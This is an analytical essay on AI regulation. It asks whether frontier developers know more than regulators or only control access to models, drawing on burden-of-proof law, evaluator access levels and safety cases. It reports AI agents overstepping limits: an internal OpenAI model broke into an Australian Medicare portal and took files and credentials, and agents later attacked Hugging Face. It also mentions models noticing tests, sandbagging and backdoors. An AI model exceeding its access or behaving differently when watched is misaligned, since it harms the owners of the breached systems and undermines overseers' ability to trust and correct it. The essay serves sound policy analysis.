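# Do AI Developers Know More Than Regulators, or Only Control Access to Their Models?

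## Knowing about a risk and controlling the means to find out

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawyers, researchers and campaigners have proposed requiring these companies to show that a model is safe before they develop it further or sell it. One reason given is that developers know their own products best. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duties under international law, calls it logical to put the burden of proof on AI developers because they "should fully understand the threat posed by their products" before selling them. But they may not have that understanding, since developers often admit that they are unsure what their models can do. Outsiders may lack permission to examine the models more than they lack facts that the developers already have.

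If a used-car dealer knows that a gearbox slips and the buyer does not, requiring the dealer to disclose it largely solves the problem. A landowner who has never drilled knows no more than a geologist about the oil under his field, but he decides who may drill. The geologist would learn nothing about the oil if the landowner had to disclose everything he knows. Some oil may also be too deep for any drill, and neither of them could find it whatever the terms of access.

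### Three positions a developer can be in

A *knowledge asymmetry* exists when a developer knows something about a model's risk that the regulator does not. Companies use some models only internally, and according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to learn which such models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. A regulator also cannot demand code or training data from a company when it does not know that the law covers that company. The existence of an internal model is a knowledge asymmetry because the company already knows about the model, but the company knows the model's capabilities only as far as it has tested them.

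In an *access asymmetry*, neither the developer nor the regulator knows the answer yet, but only the developer can run the test that would reveal it or let others run it. Suppose a model refuses to help with a nerve agent. To find out whether it would help, and do so competently, after being retrained to stop refusing, someone has to retrain it and test it. If the company has not done that, it does not know, and if the model is on the company's own servers, nobody else can do it without the company's permission.

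*Shared ignorance* means that no available test would settle the question, whoever ran it. The obvious example is the claim that a model lacks some harmful capability altogether. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors come from developers, government institutes and universities, states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce, so testing can prove that a model has a dangerous capability but gives little evidence that it lacks one.

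A second case is less clear. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not reliably show whether the model was aligned, meaning roughly that it would behave as its makers intend when nobody was checking. Neither the developer nor the evaluator seems to have known the answer, but an evaluator who could examine the model's internals might have learned more, in which case part of the problem was access.

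The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the expert review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, draws a similar line between "gaps in scientific understanding" and "information asymmetries". But it counts both undisclosed training data and outsiders' lack of access to internal models as information asymmetries, which makes the category too broad for deciding what to do. A duty to disclose can make developers share what they know, but it can't supply the results of a test that nobody has run.

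A developer can be in all three positions at once with the same model and the same danger, such as biological weapons. The company can look up which virology material it left in the training data. It may not know how well the model would guide a novice after retraining, because its staff have not tested this. And nobody, including the company, can show that the safeguards will withstand every prompt a user might try. Whether the developer knows more than the regulator therefore depends on the question, and the answer can change over time. If the company runs the retraining test and keeps the result to itself, an access asymmetry becomes a knowledge asymmetry.

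### What there is to test, and who tests it

A frontier model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, that are set during training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, retrain it and inspect its *activations*, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights for anyone to download. This mostly removes the access asymmetry, at least for people with the hardware and skill to use the weights, although the training data often stays private. Developers of *closed* models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model through an app or a programming interface.

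When developers release a new model, they often publish a *system card*, a document describing how they trained and tested it. Much of the card covers capability tests. These include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks; red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and adapt to what they find; and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A developer's *safety evidence* consists of such test results, company records, and the arguments it builds on them.

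The value of a test result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show the full extent of a capability during a test. Testers can do this with better prompts, added software tools or retraining. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR, an independent testing organisation, found in 2024 that differences in elicitation changed the results on certain tasks much more than differences between model versions did. A low score may therefore reflect the tester's effort more than the model's capability. Some of the strongest elicitation techniques require more access than a chat window provides, so control over access can affect what a test finds.

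An *external evaluator* is a government institute or independent organisation that tests a developer's models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the best-known government testers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer, with access to its internal models and records.

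### How much an evaluator gets to see

With *black-box access*, an evaluator sees only a model's outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some further information, such as the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. *White-box access* adds access to the weights and internal activations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns this scale into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and adds that evaluators also need time and information about the model. It counts reasoning text as black-box access, so its lowest level includes more than the black-box access described above. The paper responds to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks the companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

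| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries and outputs, reasoning text, versions from earlier in training, a version without training to refuse, safety filters on or off | AL1 plus retraining on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, output probabilities, the filters' responses | AL2 plus full access to activations, retraining towards a goal that the evaluator defines, the filters themselves |
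| Information | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements on internal test results, how the safeguards work and perform | AL1 plus detailed internal test methods, tool configurations and settings | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
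| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

The 20 days come from the Code, but evaluators have sometimes had much less time. Apollo and the UK institute, for example, got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The benefit of deeper access is easiest to see with output probabilities. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 10,000 tries to see the answer once and many more to measure its rate, while one who can read the probabilities can estimate the rate from far fewer. Retraining helps testers tell a model that cannot do something from one that merely refuses. Activations may help them spot *sandbagging*, where a model performs below its real ability in a test. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have uncovered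 harmful behaviour in open-weight models that questioning alone missed. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model.

Documents cannot replace any of this. A backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the full dataset. The table's information row covers what the company already knows, while the rows on model access and time cover what someone could find out. Even AL3 does not help with a question that no known method can answer.

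With deeper access, an outsider can use output probabilities to work out a closed model's size and architecture, and the company has to assign staff to safeguards and supervision. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems and that AL2 is within their reach today. They also admit that they based the levels on public accounts of past access and on one reading of a loosely worded Code, so the access companies actually give may differ.

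### The affirmative safety proposal

Affirmative safety is the rule that a developer must show that risks are below a set threshold before it proceeds. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which regulators name categories of risk and set the highest acceptable probability for each, and the developer must present evidence that its activities stay under those limits. The illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

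The paper offers these numbers only as illustrations, but a regulator would have to add a time period as well as choose the final numbers, because the paper gives none. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year is very different from 1 in 100,000 per model, or for the whole industry for all time. One of the nuclear rules the paper cites as a precedent does include a period, requiring a reactor design to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

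The evidence comes in four kinds. Behavioural evidence concerns what a model puts out. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice gives the feedback that trains a model for a task, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or has learned to tell the novice what he wants to hear. Cognitive evidence comes from the model's internals. A developer might take models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, some of them trained to ignore instructions when nobody is watching, and try to identify those from the internals alone. Developmental evidence comes from the training process, ideally as a mathematical proof that any model built that way stays within known bounds. Operational evidence covers how well the company guards the weights against theft, how its staff treat safety worries, and what it would do in an emergency.

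These four kinds of evidence are not equally available. A company could hand over much of the operational evidence immediately. Behavioural evidence requires tests, which for closed models need the developer's cooperation. The other two kinds were still mostly hopes when the paper came out. Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which work on tracing the mechanisms inside a model had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety, and they knew of few formal guarantees for frontier systems. Miotti (2025) makes much the same proposal in *Taking control* and concedes that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety in practice. The rule therefore demands some evidence that neither developers nor regulators know how to produce.

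A developer would typically present its evidence as a *safety case*, which the developer writes and an evaluator assesses. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The definition also includes a time limit, which the biological weapons threshold lacks. The probability of catastrophe must stay below some figure, 0.1% in the paper's example, over a stated period of deployment.

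The simplest argument in such a case is that the model cannot do the harm. A red team works out how someone could use the model to cause a disaster, designs a stand-in task for each method, and shows that the model fails these tasks even after being retrained to do them. Clymer and colleagues think the weak point is the assumption that the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates. A second problem is that an evaluator with AL1 access could read the case but could not repeat its central test, because retraining requires AL2 access.

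"Burden of proof", a phrase used throughout these proposals, covers two duties that lawyers distinguish. The *burden of production* is the duty to provide evidence on a question. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Affirmative safety puts both on the developer, which must provide the evidence and may not proceed if it leaves the question open. A rule could also put only one of them on the developer. If a government institute ran the tests and the regulator could forbid release when the results were unclear, the developer would bear only the burden of persuasion. It would bear only the burden of production if it paid for every test and could go ahead unless one showed danger, which is roughly how Miotti describes the voluntary scaling policies he attacks.

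Wasil and colleagues defend the double burden by pointing to nuclear power and other high-risk industries, where developers also carry it. Their defense does not depend on AI companies knowing more than their regulators. If anything, they question how much developers know, since they treat poor understanding of a system as a source of risk in itself and would require developers to prove that they understand their own systems. Superior knowledge matters much more to an argument from cost, which would place the duty on the *least-cost evidence producer*, the party that can supply reliable evidence on a disputed fact at the lowest total cost.

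## The rule that the party with the cheapest evidence should supply it

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, argued in the 1820s that a court should place the burden of proof, case by case, on the party who could meet it with the least delay, trouble and expense. On this view it does not matter who started the dispute. A defendant who has the decisive letter in his desk should produce it, even though the claimant made the accusation.

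Courts normally make the claimant prove the claim, but they allow exceptions that fit Bentham's principle. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) collects several from American law. When a lender sues for a debt, the borrower has to prove he has paid, because he can produce a receipt, whereas the lender would have to prove that no payment arrived. In the tax court the taxpayer carries the burden, although the tax authority brought the case, because he has better access to evidence of his finances.

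### Facts "peculiarly within the knowledge" of one party

American courts also have a rule, based on fairness, that a litigant should not have to establish facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". The U.S. Supreme Court applied it in *Campbell v. United States* (1961). A witness at a bank robbery trial said that an FBI agent had written down his account of the robbery, and the defendants wanted to use the document in cross-examining the witness. The prosecutor said that he had only the agent's report of the interview and did not know whether any notes had ever existed. The trial judge told the defendants to call the agent themselves if they thought he would help them. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have called the agent or made the government produce him.

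The Court relied on both knowledge and access. The government knew what the report contained, and the defendants did not. It also employed the agent, so it either knew how he came to write the report or could easily ask him. The prosecutor's ignorance about the notes was therefore no excuse. But the defendants could have called the agent too, so the government did not control access as completely as the owner of a closed model does. *Campbell* is also a weak precedent for moving the burden of proof at a trial, because the Court said the ordinary rules on burdens did not govern the judge's inquiry.

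The Court limited the rule in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), in which parents challenged a school district's education plan for their child. The statute did not assign the burden of persuasion, so the Court started from the default that plaintiffs ordinarily bear the risk of failing to prove their claims (JURIST, *Special education burden of proof ruling*, 2005). The parents argued that the district should bear the burden because it knew more than they did. The Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it because the statute already gave parents a realistic chance to get the evidence and find an expert who could match the government's. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, wrote that no single principle settles who should bear the burden in every case.

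*Schaffer* matters for AI because the Court treated access as an alternative to shifting the burden. If regulators had specialist staff and deep access to frontier models, their position would be more like that of the parents, and the argument that developers know more would be weaker. Courtroom rules do not bind a legislature designing a licensing system, but the legislature could use the same reasoning.

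### Who brings the evidence and who bears the doubt

Bentham's principle mainly supports placing the burden of production on the party with the cheapest evidence. If a developer can run a test more cheaply than a regulator, that is a reason to make the developer run it, but not much of a reason to make the developer lose when the test is inconclusive.

Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, points out that if the burden of persuasion were only a tie-breaker, as lawyers often describe it, it would almost never apply, because a court's belief will hardly ever land on exactly 50%. Setting the threshold above 50% gives the burden a larger effect, but requires a reason for the law to favour one side. Sanchirico's reason is the cost of trials. A court cannot tell in advance which cases are worth hearing, so it announces that plaintiffs will get nothing unless they prove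 their claims with enough certainty, and people with weak cases do not sue. This works only if plaintiffs have a good idea of how strong their cases are.

Affirmative safety sets a threshold far from the point where the evidence is evenly balanced. Under its illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000, a developer that convinced the regulator the chance of a biological catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 would still fail. The developer's easier access to evidence doesn't justify such a strict threshold, though the size of the possible harm may.

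### How Hay and Spier compare the costs

Hay and Spier model the principle of cheapest evidence as a lawsuit. The plaintiff claims that something happened, for example that a surgeon was careless, and the defendant denies it. They use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production, so the party who bears it loses if nobody presents evidence. They assume that both parties have access to evidence that settles the question, and that both know what it shows. They also assume that the court sees all of this evidence or none of it, and that presenting it costs little enough that a party will present it whenever he needs it to win.

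Suppose the plaintiff has the burden of proof. The defendant then has no reason to present anything. If the evidence shows that X happened, presenting it can only hurt him, and if it shows that X did not happen, he wins without presenting it. The plaintiff presents the evidence if it shows that X happened, because she would lose without it. If it shows that X did not happen, she doesn't present it, because she would pay to do so and still lose. When the defendant has the burden instead, he presents the evidence only if it shows that X did not happen, and the plaintiff presents nothing.

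The party with the burden therefore pays only when the evidence is on his side. The expected cost of giving him the burden is the cost of presenting his evidence multiplied by the probability that he is right. To keep expected costs down, the court should give the burden to the plaintiff if

P(X) × plaintiff's cost of showing X < P(not X) × defendant's cost of showing not-X

An invented example shows that the party with the cheaper evidence should not always have to supply it. Suppose a regulator sues a developer, claiming that a model is unsafe to release. Proving that the model is unsafe would cost the regulator 20, while proving that it is safe would cost the developer 2.

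| Share of releases that are unsafe | Expected cost if the regulator must prove danger | Expected cost if the developer must prove safety | Who should carry the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 | Regulator |
| 20% | 0.20 × 20 = 4.0 | 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 | Developer |

The developer's evidence is ten times cheaper in both rows. But when 5% of releases are unsafe, developers would have to prove safety 95 times in every 100 releases, while the regulator would have to prove danger only five times. The two rules cost the same when about 9% of releases are unsafe. So even within the model, choosing between the rules requires knowing both who can produce evidence more cheaply and how often developers' releases are unsafe, and there is no agreed figure for how often frontier models are.

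The relevant probability can change with what the court already knows about the case. Hay and Spier suppose that evidence costs the plaintiff 50% more than the defendant and that 90% of people take proper care. The plaintiff should then have the burden unless the facts already before the court are more than six times as likely after carelessness as after care. A surgical instrument left inside the patient would probably be enough to shift the burden to the defendant, but a failed operation probably would not, since careful surgeons' operations fail too.

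With the invented AI costs and 5% of releases unsafe, the burden should move to the developer once a warning sign appears that is more than 1.9 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. A worrying result in an early test might be enough. American discrimination law uses a similar sequence. If women who lost their jobs show that their employer treated men in a similar position differently, the employer must produce evidence of another reason.

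### What changes when nobody knows the answer

The model fits AI badly because it assumes both parties already know what the evidence shows. In the example, the regulator spends nothing on the 95 safe releases because it knows they are safe. A real regulator could not pick out the five unsafe ones before anyone had tested them.

Suppose neither side knows whether a release is safe, and a conclusive test of each release costs the regulator 20 and the developer 2. Whichever side is responsible must now test all 100 releases, so the share that turns out to be unsafe no longer affects the cost of testing, and the comparison is between 20 and 2. Bentham's principle therefore applies again in its plain form when the asymmetry is one of access. But the relevant cost is now the cost of finding out, which for the regulator depends partly on the access the developer allows.

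Hay and Spier conclude that leaving the evidence to the parties is likely to be cheaper than having the court investigate, unless the court can gather it at considerably lower cost. A court does not know what it will find, so it pays to investigate every case, while an informed plaintiff pays only in the cases she would win. This saving depends on the parties knowing what the evidence would show. If a developer has not tested its model either, a government institute can test it without losing that saving.

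A developer's silence is also harder to interpret. Hay and Spier imagine a videotape that shows conclusively whether the defendant was careless. Both parties know what is on it, and everyone expects the plaintiff to win if neither shows it. If the defendant does not show it, the court can conclude that he was careless, whether the law requires 1% or 99% certainty. A regulator could reason the same way about a developer it knew had run a conclusive test. If the developer may never have run one, its silence could mean that it has a bad result or no result.

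When no conclusive test exists, assigning the burden of production cannot settle the question, however much the developer spends. Who loses then depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. Hay and Spier treat that burden as part of the standard of proof and leave it out of their comparison of costs.

Uncertainty also leads to wrong outcomes, which Hay and Spier's model leaves out because the party who is right always wins. *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, which Hay published the same year, includes the harm that wrong outcomes do to society and lets the plaintiff be unsure of her case. Hay argues that if plaintiffs always knew whether their claims were good, and every dispute went to trial, nobody would bring a bad claim. Courts could then put the burden of proof on defendants, and since defendants would have no evidence to present, nobody would spend anything on proof. In Hay's account,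 the usual rule, which puts the burden on plaintiffs, can make sense because plaintiffs may be unsure of their claims or may be hoping for a settlement.

Hay finds that giving a party the burden of proof is more costly when that party is more likely to be right, its evidence costs more, it has more at stake, or a wrong decision against it would do more harm. For frontier AI, this harm could outweigh the other factors, because a wrong decision against the regulator allows a dangerous model to be released.

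To extend the invented example, suppose that 5% of releases are unsafe, that the regulator fails to prove the danger in one unsafe release out of ten, and that each failure costs society 1,000. This adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5 to the expected cost of making the regulator prove danger, which is five times the regulator's spending on evidence in the table. Making the developer prove safety also leads to mistakes. A safe model stays off the market if its developer cannot prove its safety, and the regulator may allow a dangerous model because it passed a weak test.

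### Separate evidence and the incentive to take care

Hay and Spier assume that either party could present the same body of evidence. In practice, a developer may have its internal test results while outside testers have records of successful attacks. If a judge weighs everything the parties present, each favourable item improves a party's chances whatever the other side has shown. Both will therefore present whatever helps them, regardless of who has the burden of proof, and the saving in Hay and Spier's model disappears.

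This objection is good when both sides already have their evidence, but much weaker when someone still has to run the test. A developer that fears a bad result has a reason not to test, but it has a reason to test if it would lose without evidence. The burden also still determines who loses if neither side has evidence.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, raises a different objection, which treats litigation as a way to influence what people do before any dispute arises. He finds that when the question is how one party behaved, putting the burden of proof on the other party has the strongest effect on incentives. The law often does this. An injured person has to prove that the defendant was negligent, and the defendant typically has to prove that the injured person was careless too. Applied to AI, this would mean that regulators should have to prove that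 developers were careless.

An appendix to Hay and Spier's paper shows one way this can happen. A careful defendant who has the burden of proof must pay for his precautions and, if an accident happens anyway, pay again to prove that he took them. Suppose precautions cost 6 and reduce the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%, damages are 100, and presenting evidence costs 50. A careless defendant expects to pay 10 in damages. If the plaintiff has the burden, a careful defendant pays only the 6 for precautions, so taking care saves him 4. If the defendant has the burden, he also expects to pay 1 for evidence, so taking care saves him only 3. He takes care in both cases, as Hay and Spier conclude he will whenever precautions are worth their cost, but he gains more from it when the plaintiff has to prove carelessness.

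In this example the plaintiff can always prove carelessness if it occurred. A regulator that cannot test the model often could not prove it, and a developer that knew this would have less to fear. Regulators also want developers to test their models, but if only proof of danger can stop a release, a developer may do better by not looking for any. Requiring evidence of safety before release removes that advantage, although careful developers then have to pay to produce it for every release. Sanchirico's objection would be much stronger if outside evaluators had enough access to catch a careless developer.

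### Facts that a manufacturer could have found

Product liability law has long dealt with manufacturers who say they did not know about a danger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had become ill after more than thirty years of working with asbestos products. The court held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test its products, doing as much research as the danger called for. There was evidence that none of the companies had tested how their products affected the workers who used them.

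Under this standard, an injured person does not have to prove that the company knew about the danger, which might require access to its files. He can instead show that an expert doing proper research would have found it. A company therefore cannot protect itself by running no tests. The court dealt with the company's ignorance by extending its duties, and left the burden of proof on the injured person.

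Courts also sometimes shift the burden of proof. When a product causes the kind of accident that usually results from a defect, such as a soft-drink bottle exploding, they may require the maker to show that the product was not defective. According to Hay and Spier, courts do this because such an accident is much more likely if the product was defective. Some courts also ask whether the defendant had exclusive control over the thing that caused the injury. Hay and Spier suggest that such control gives the defendant better access to evidence of what happened.

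The duty to test fits an access asymmetry well because it covers facts that the manufacturer does not know but could find out. It does not cover a danger that no expert could have discovered at the time. Another drawback for frontier models is that the duty is enforced through a lawsuit, after someone has been harmed. Borel won his case, but only after decades of exposure. A rule that requires tests before release applies the same duty earlier, but a regulator has to enforce it without an injured person as evidence of harm.

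### The argument as AI writers make it

Writers on AI sometimes treat having the evidence and understanding the danger as the same thing. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its case against French nuclear testing, and Judge Weeramantry dissented from the Court's decision. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reports that he thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when a threat might be irreversible, because the party causing it may have most of the necessary information. The paper presents its own argument about AI developers as similar, but Weeramantry was concerned with who has the information, while the paper says developers "should fully understand" the threat.

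The word "should" could mean that developers are likely to know something or that they have a duty to learn it. The first reading conflicts with the paper's introduction, which quotes an open letter about AI systems that "not even their creators" can understand, predict or reliably control. Reading it as a duty better fits the paper's later argument that regulators should not authorise AI products until the potential adverse effects are fully understood.

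The paper's environmental precedents are also about learning. The UN's World Charter for Nature states that activities should not proceed where potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report scientific studies showing that this would do no harm. This requirement applied whether or not those states already knew if the dumping would be harmful.

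For AI, a demand for full understanding goes further than a duty to test, because a developer could run every available test and still not meet it. When neither the developer nor the regulator has that understanding, the demand would work as a ban. Reversing the burden of proof also has little support in international law so far, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* concedes. The paper notes that in the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden.

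Other proposals depend less on what developers know. The proof of understanding that Wasil and colleagues would require obliges developers to learn. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend affirmative safety as an incentive for developers to comply with risk thresholds. They would also build a margin of safety into the thresholds because risk estimates are uncertain. Neither recommendation requires the developer to know more than the regulator, and the case for a safety margin would be just as strong if a government laboratory could run every test more cheaply.

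## What developers know that regulators do not

Some of these proposals would make sense even if developers had no special knowledge, but developers know many facts about their models that regulators don't. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that companies could give governments, including current and planned training runs, safety test results, near misses, and cases in which internal procedures failed. The lead author wrote the paper at Google DeepMind and two co-authors worked there, so the list probably reflects what such a company records.

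A regulator could discover some facts about a closed model without the company's help, but not others.

| What the developer has | Could a regulator learn it alone? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of which unreleased models exist and how staff use them | Rarely, unless an employee talks or a model does something visible outside the company |
| Records of training data and computing power | In part. A released model's answers give hints about its data, and a company's chip purchases and electricity use give a rough idea of its total computing power, but not of what went into one model |
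| Intermediate versions saved during training | No, if the company keeps them on its own servers |
| Unpublished test results | Not the results themselves, though a regulator could run similar tests on a released model as far as its access allows |
| Incident logs | Only what an incident leaves on other people's systems |
| Known weaknesses in safeguards | In part. Testers can find weaknesses in a released model by trial and error, but not which ones the company already knows about |
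| Skill in elicitation | In part. Outside testers can develop their own, usually with less time and access |

Developers' skill at elicitation, or getting the most out of a model, is harder to share with regulators than their other knowledge. A company can send a regulator its test results, but its staff learn which prompts and tools work best by using the model for months, and detailed test methods would pass on only some of that skill. Governments also know things that developers do not. Kolt and colleagues suggest that national security experts who hear of a new biological or cyber capability could propose further tests, so regulators may have a better idea of what to look for on some dangers.

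When a developer doesn't publish safety test results, outsiders may not know whether any exist. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. For weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested Gemini for safety at all, though Google knew and could easily have told a regulator. Outside testers could have examined the released model, but that would not have revealed what Google had done before releasing it.

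### Models that never leave the company

Once a model is on sale, regulators can learn about it from users' reports, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors, no matter what the company discloses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a model used only by the company's staff produces none of these signals.

An internal model may also differ a good deal from the version on sale. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal model read private code, change experimental software or start training runs. A regulator who tested the public version would learn little about what an internal version could do with those permissions.

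Internal models can also change without any announcement. In the paper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, although the company judged each change too small to report. The company would know about each change, but it would not know their combined effect without a new test.

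A regulator cannot demand records from a company it does not know the law covers, so some violations could stay hidden. Under a 2025 US federal bill, a company could break the rules with an internal model for years, and the government would have no way to find out unless an employee reported it or the company released the model. New York's law requires large developers to register, which tells the state who they are but not which models they run internally. Nuclear regulators avoid much of this problem by keeping inspectors at the plants, with live access to monitoring data.

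### What four companies told METR

The best evidence of how much companies know about their internal models comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It assesses the risk from AI *agents* inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their full reasoning text. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.

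METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that METR received private reports of incidents, as well as information about how the models were built. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training would affect how far an evaluator should trust the reasoning text, but it would be hard to detect from the text alone, because a model without it might produce much the same text.

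METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it reach a conclusion about the limits of the risk without the caveats in its earlier work. This is good evidence that the companies had useful information. But METR also ran its own tests on the internal models, so the report cannot show how much METR would have learned from disclosure alone.

Much less of this information reached the public. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval, but this time the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They could still remove or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions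 about risk. The public report omitted some details that supported METR's main claims, with no note that they were missing.

Any company could also withdraw from the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company did. METR says it designed the process partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

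Information that METR holds does not automatically pass to a regulator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. The pilot narrowed the gap in knowledge between four companies and one evaluator, but a government that relied on the public report learned only what the companies had agreed to release.

A developer can have more information than outsiders and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. It also gave METR non-public material to review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic presumably still knew more about its models,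 but METR could see a gap in the argument with only some of the same facts.

### Ignorance and silence in the Medicare case

Internal models do leave traces when they act on other people's computers. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, when it was already early on 19 June in Australia.

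OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach when it happened. It began reviewing its records of earlier training and testing only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government later released to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address the agency uses for security tips from the public.

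By Australian dates, OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to learn of the breach and then said nothing about it for at least 29 more. A duty to report incidents promptly would have shortened the second period, which was about a third of the time before the email. OpenAI could have shortened the first by monitoring its models more closely or reading its records sooner.

During those 54 days, OpenAI had the records of the breach but had not yet found it. The review that found it covered billions of training and test runs. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was later spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, using its own models and about 7,000 specialised chips reserved for the work. The company's advantage over a regulator at that stage was mainly its ability to find out what the records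 contained. A regulator that demanded the raw records in July would have had to do the same search, probably with far less computing power.

The government could also have detected the break-in, which happened on its own system, but it learned of it from OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

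The 29 days of silence are a much clearer case of knowledge asymmetry. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. But the delay did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

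A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September also said there was no evidence of access to credentials. Services Australia was still checking its own logs that day to confirm that the model had done only what OpenAI's notice described. The government could check OpenAI's account, but it started from what the company had told it and needed time to do so.

OpenAI also had earlier opportunities to disclose the breach. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks by then, although Altman may not have. The government lost time too, as nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's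 office did not hear of the breach until 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI says it has now informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. OpenAI could truthfully have said the same in July, before its review reached the Medicare breach. The reliability of Anthropic's answer depends on how thoroughly it searched, which Anthropic knows much better than the committee does.

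### How far the comparison with tobacco and oil companies holds

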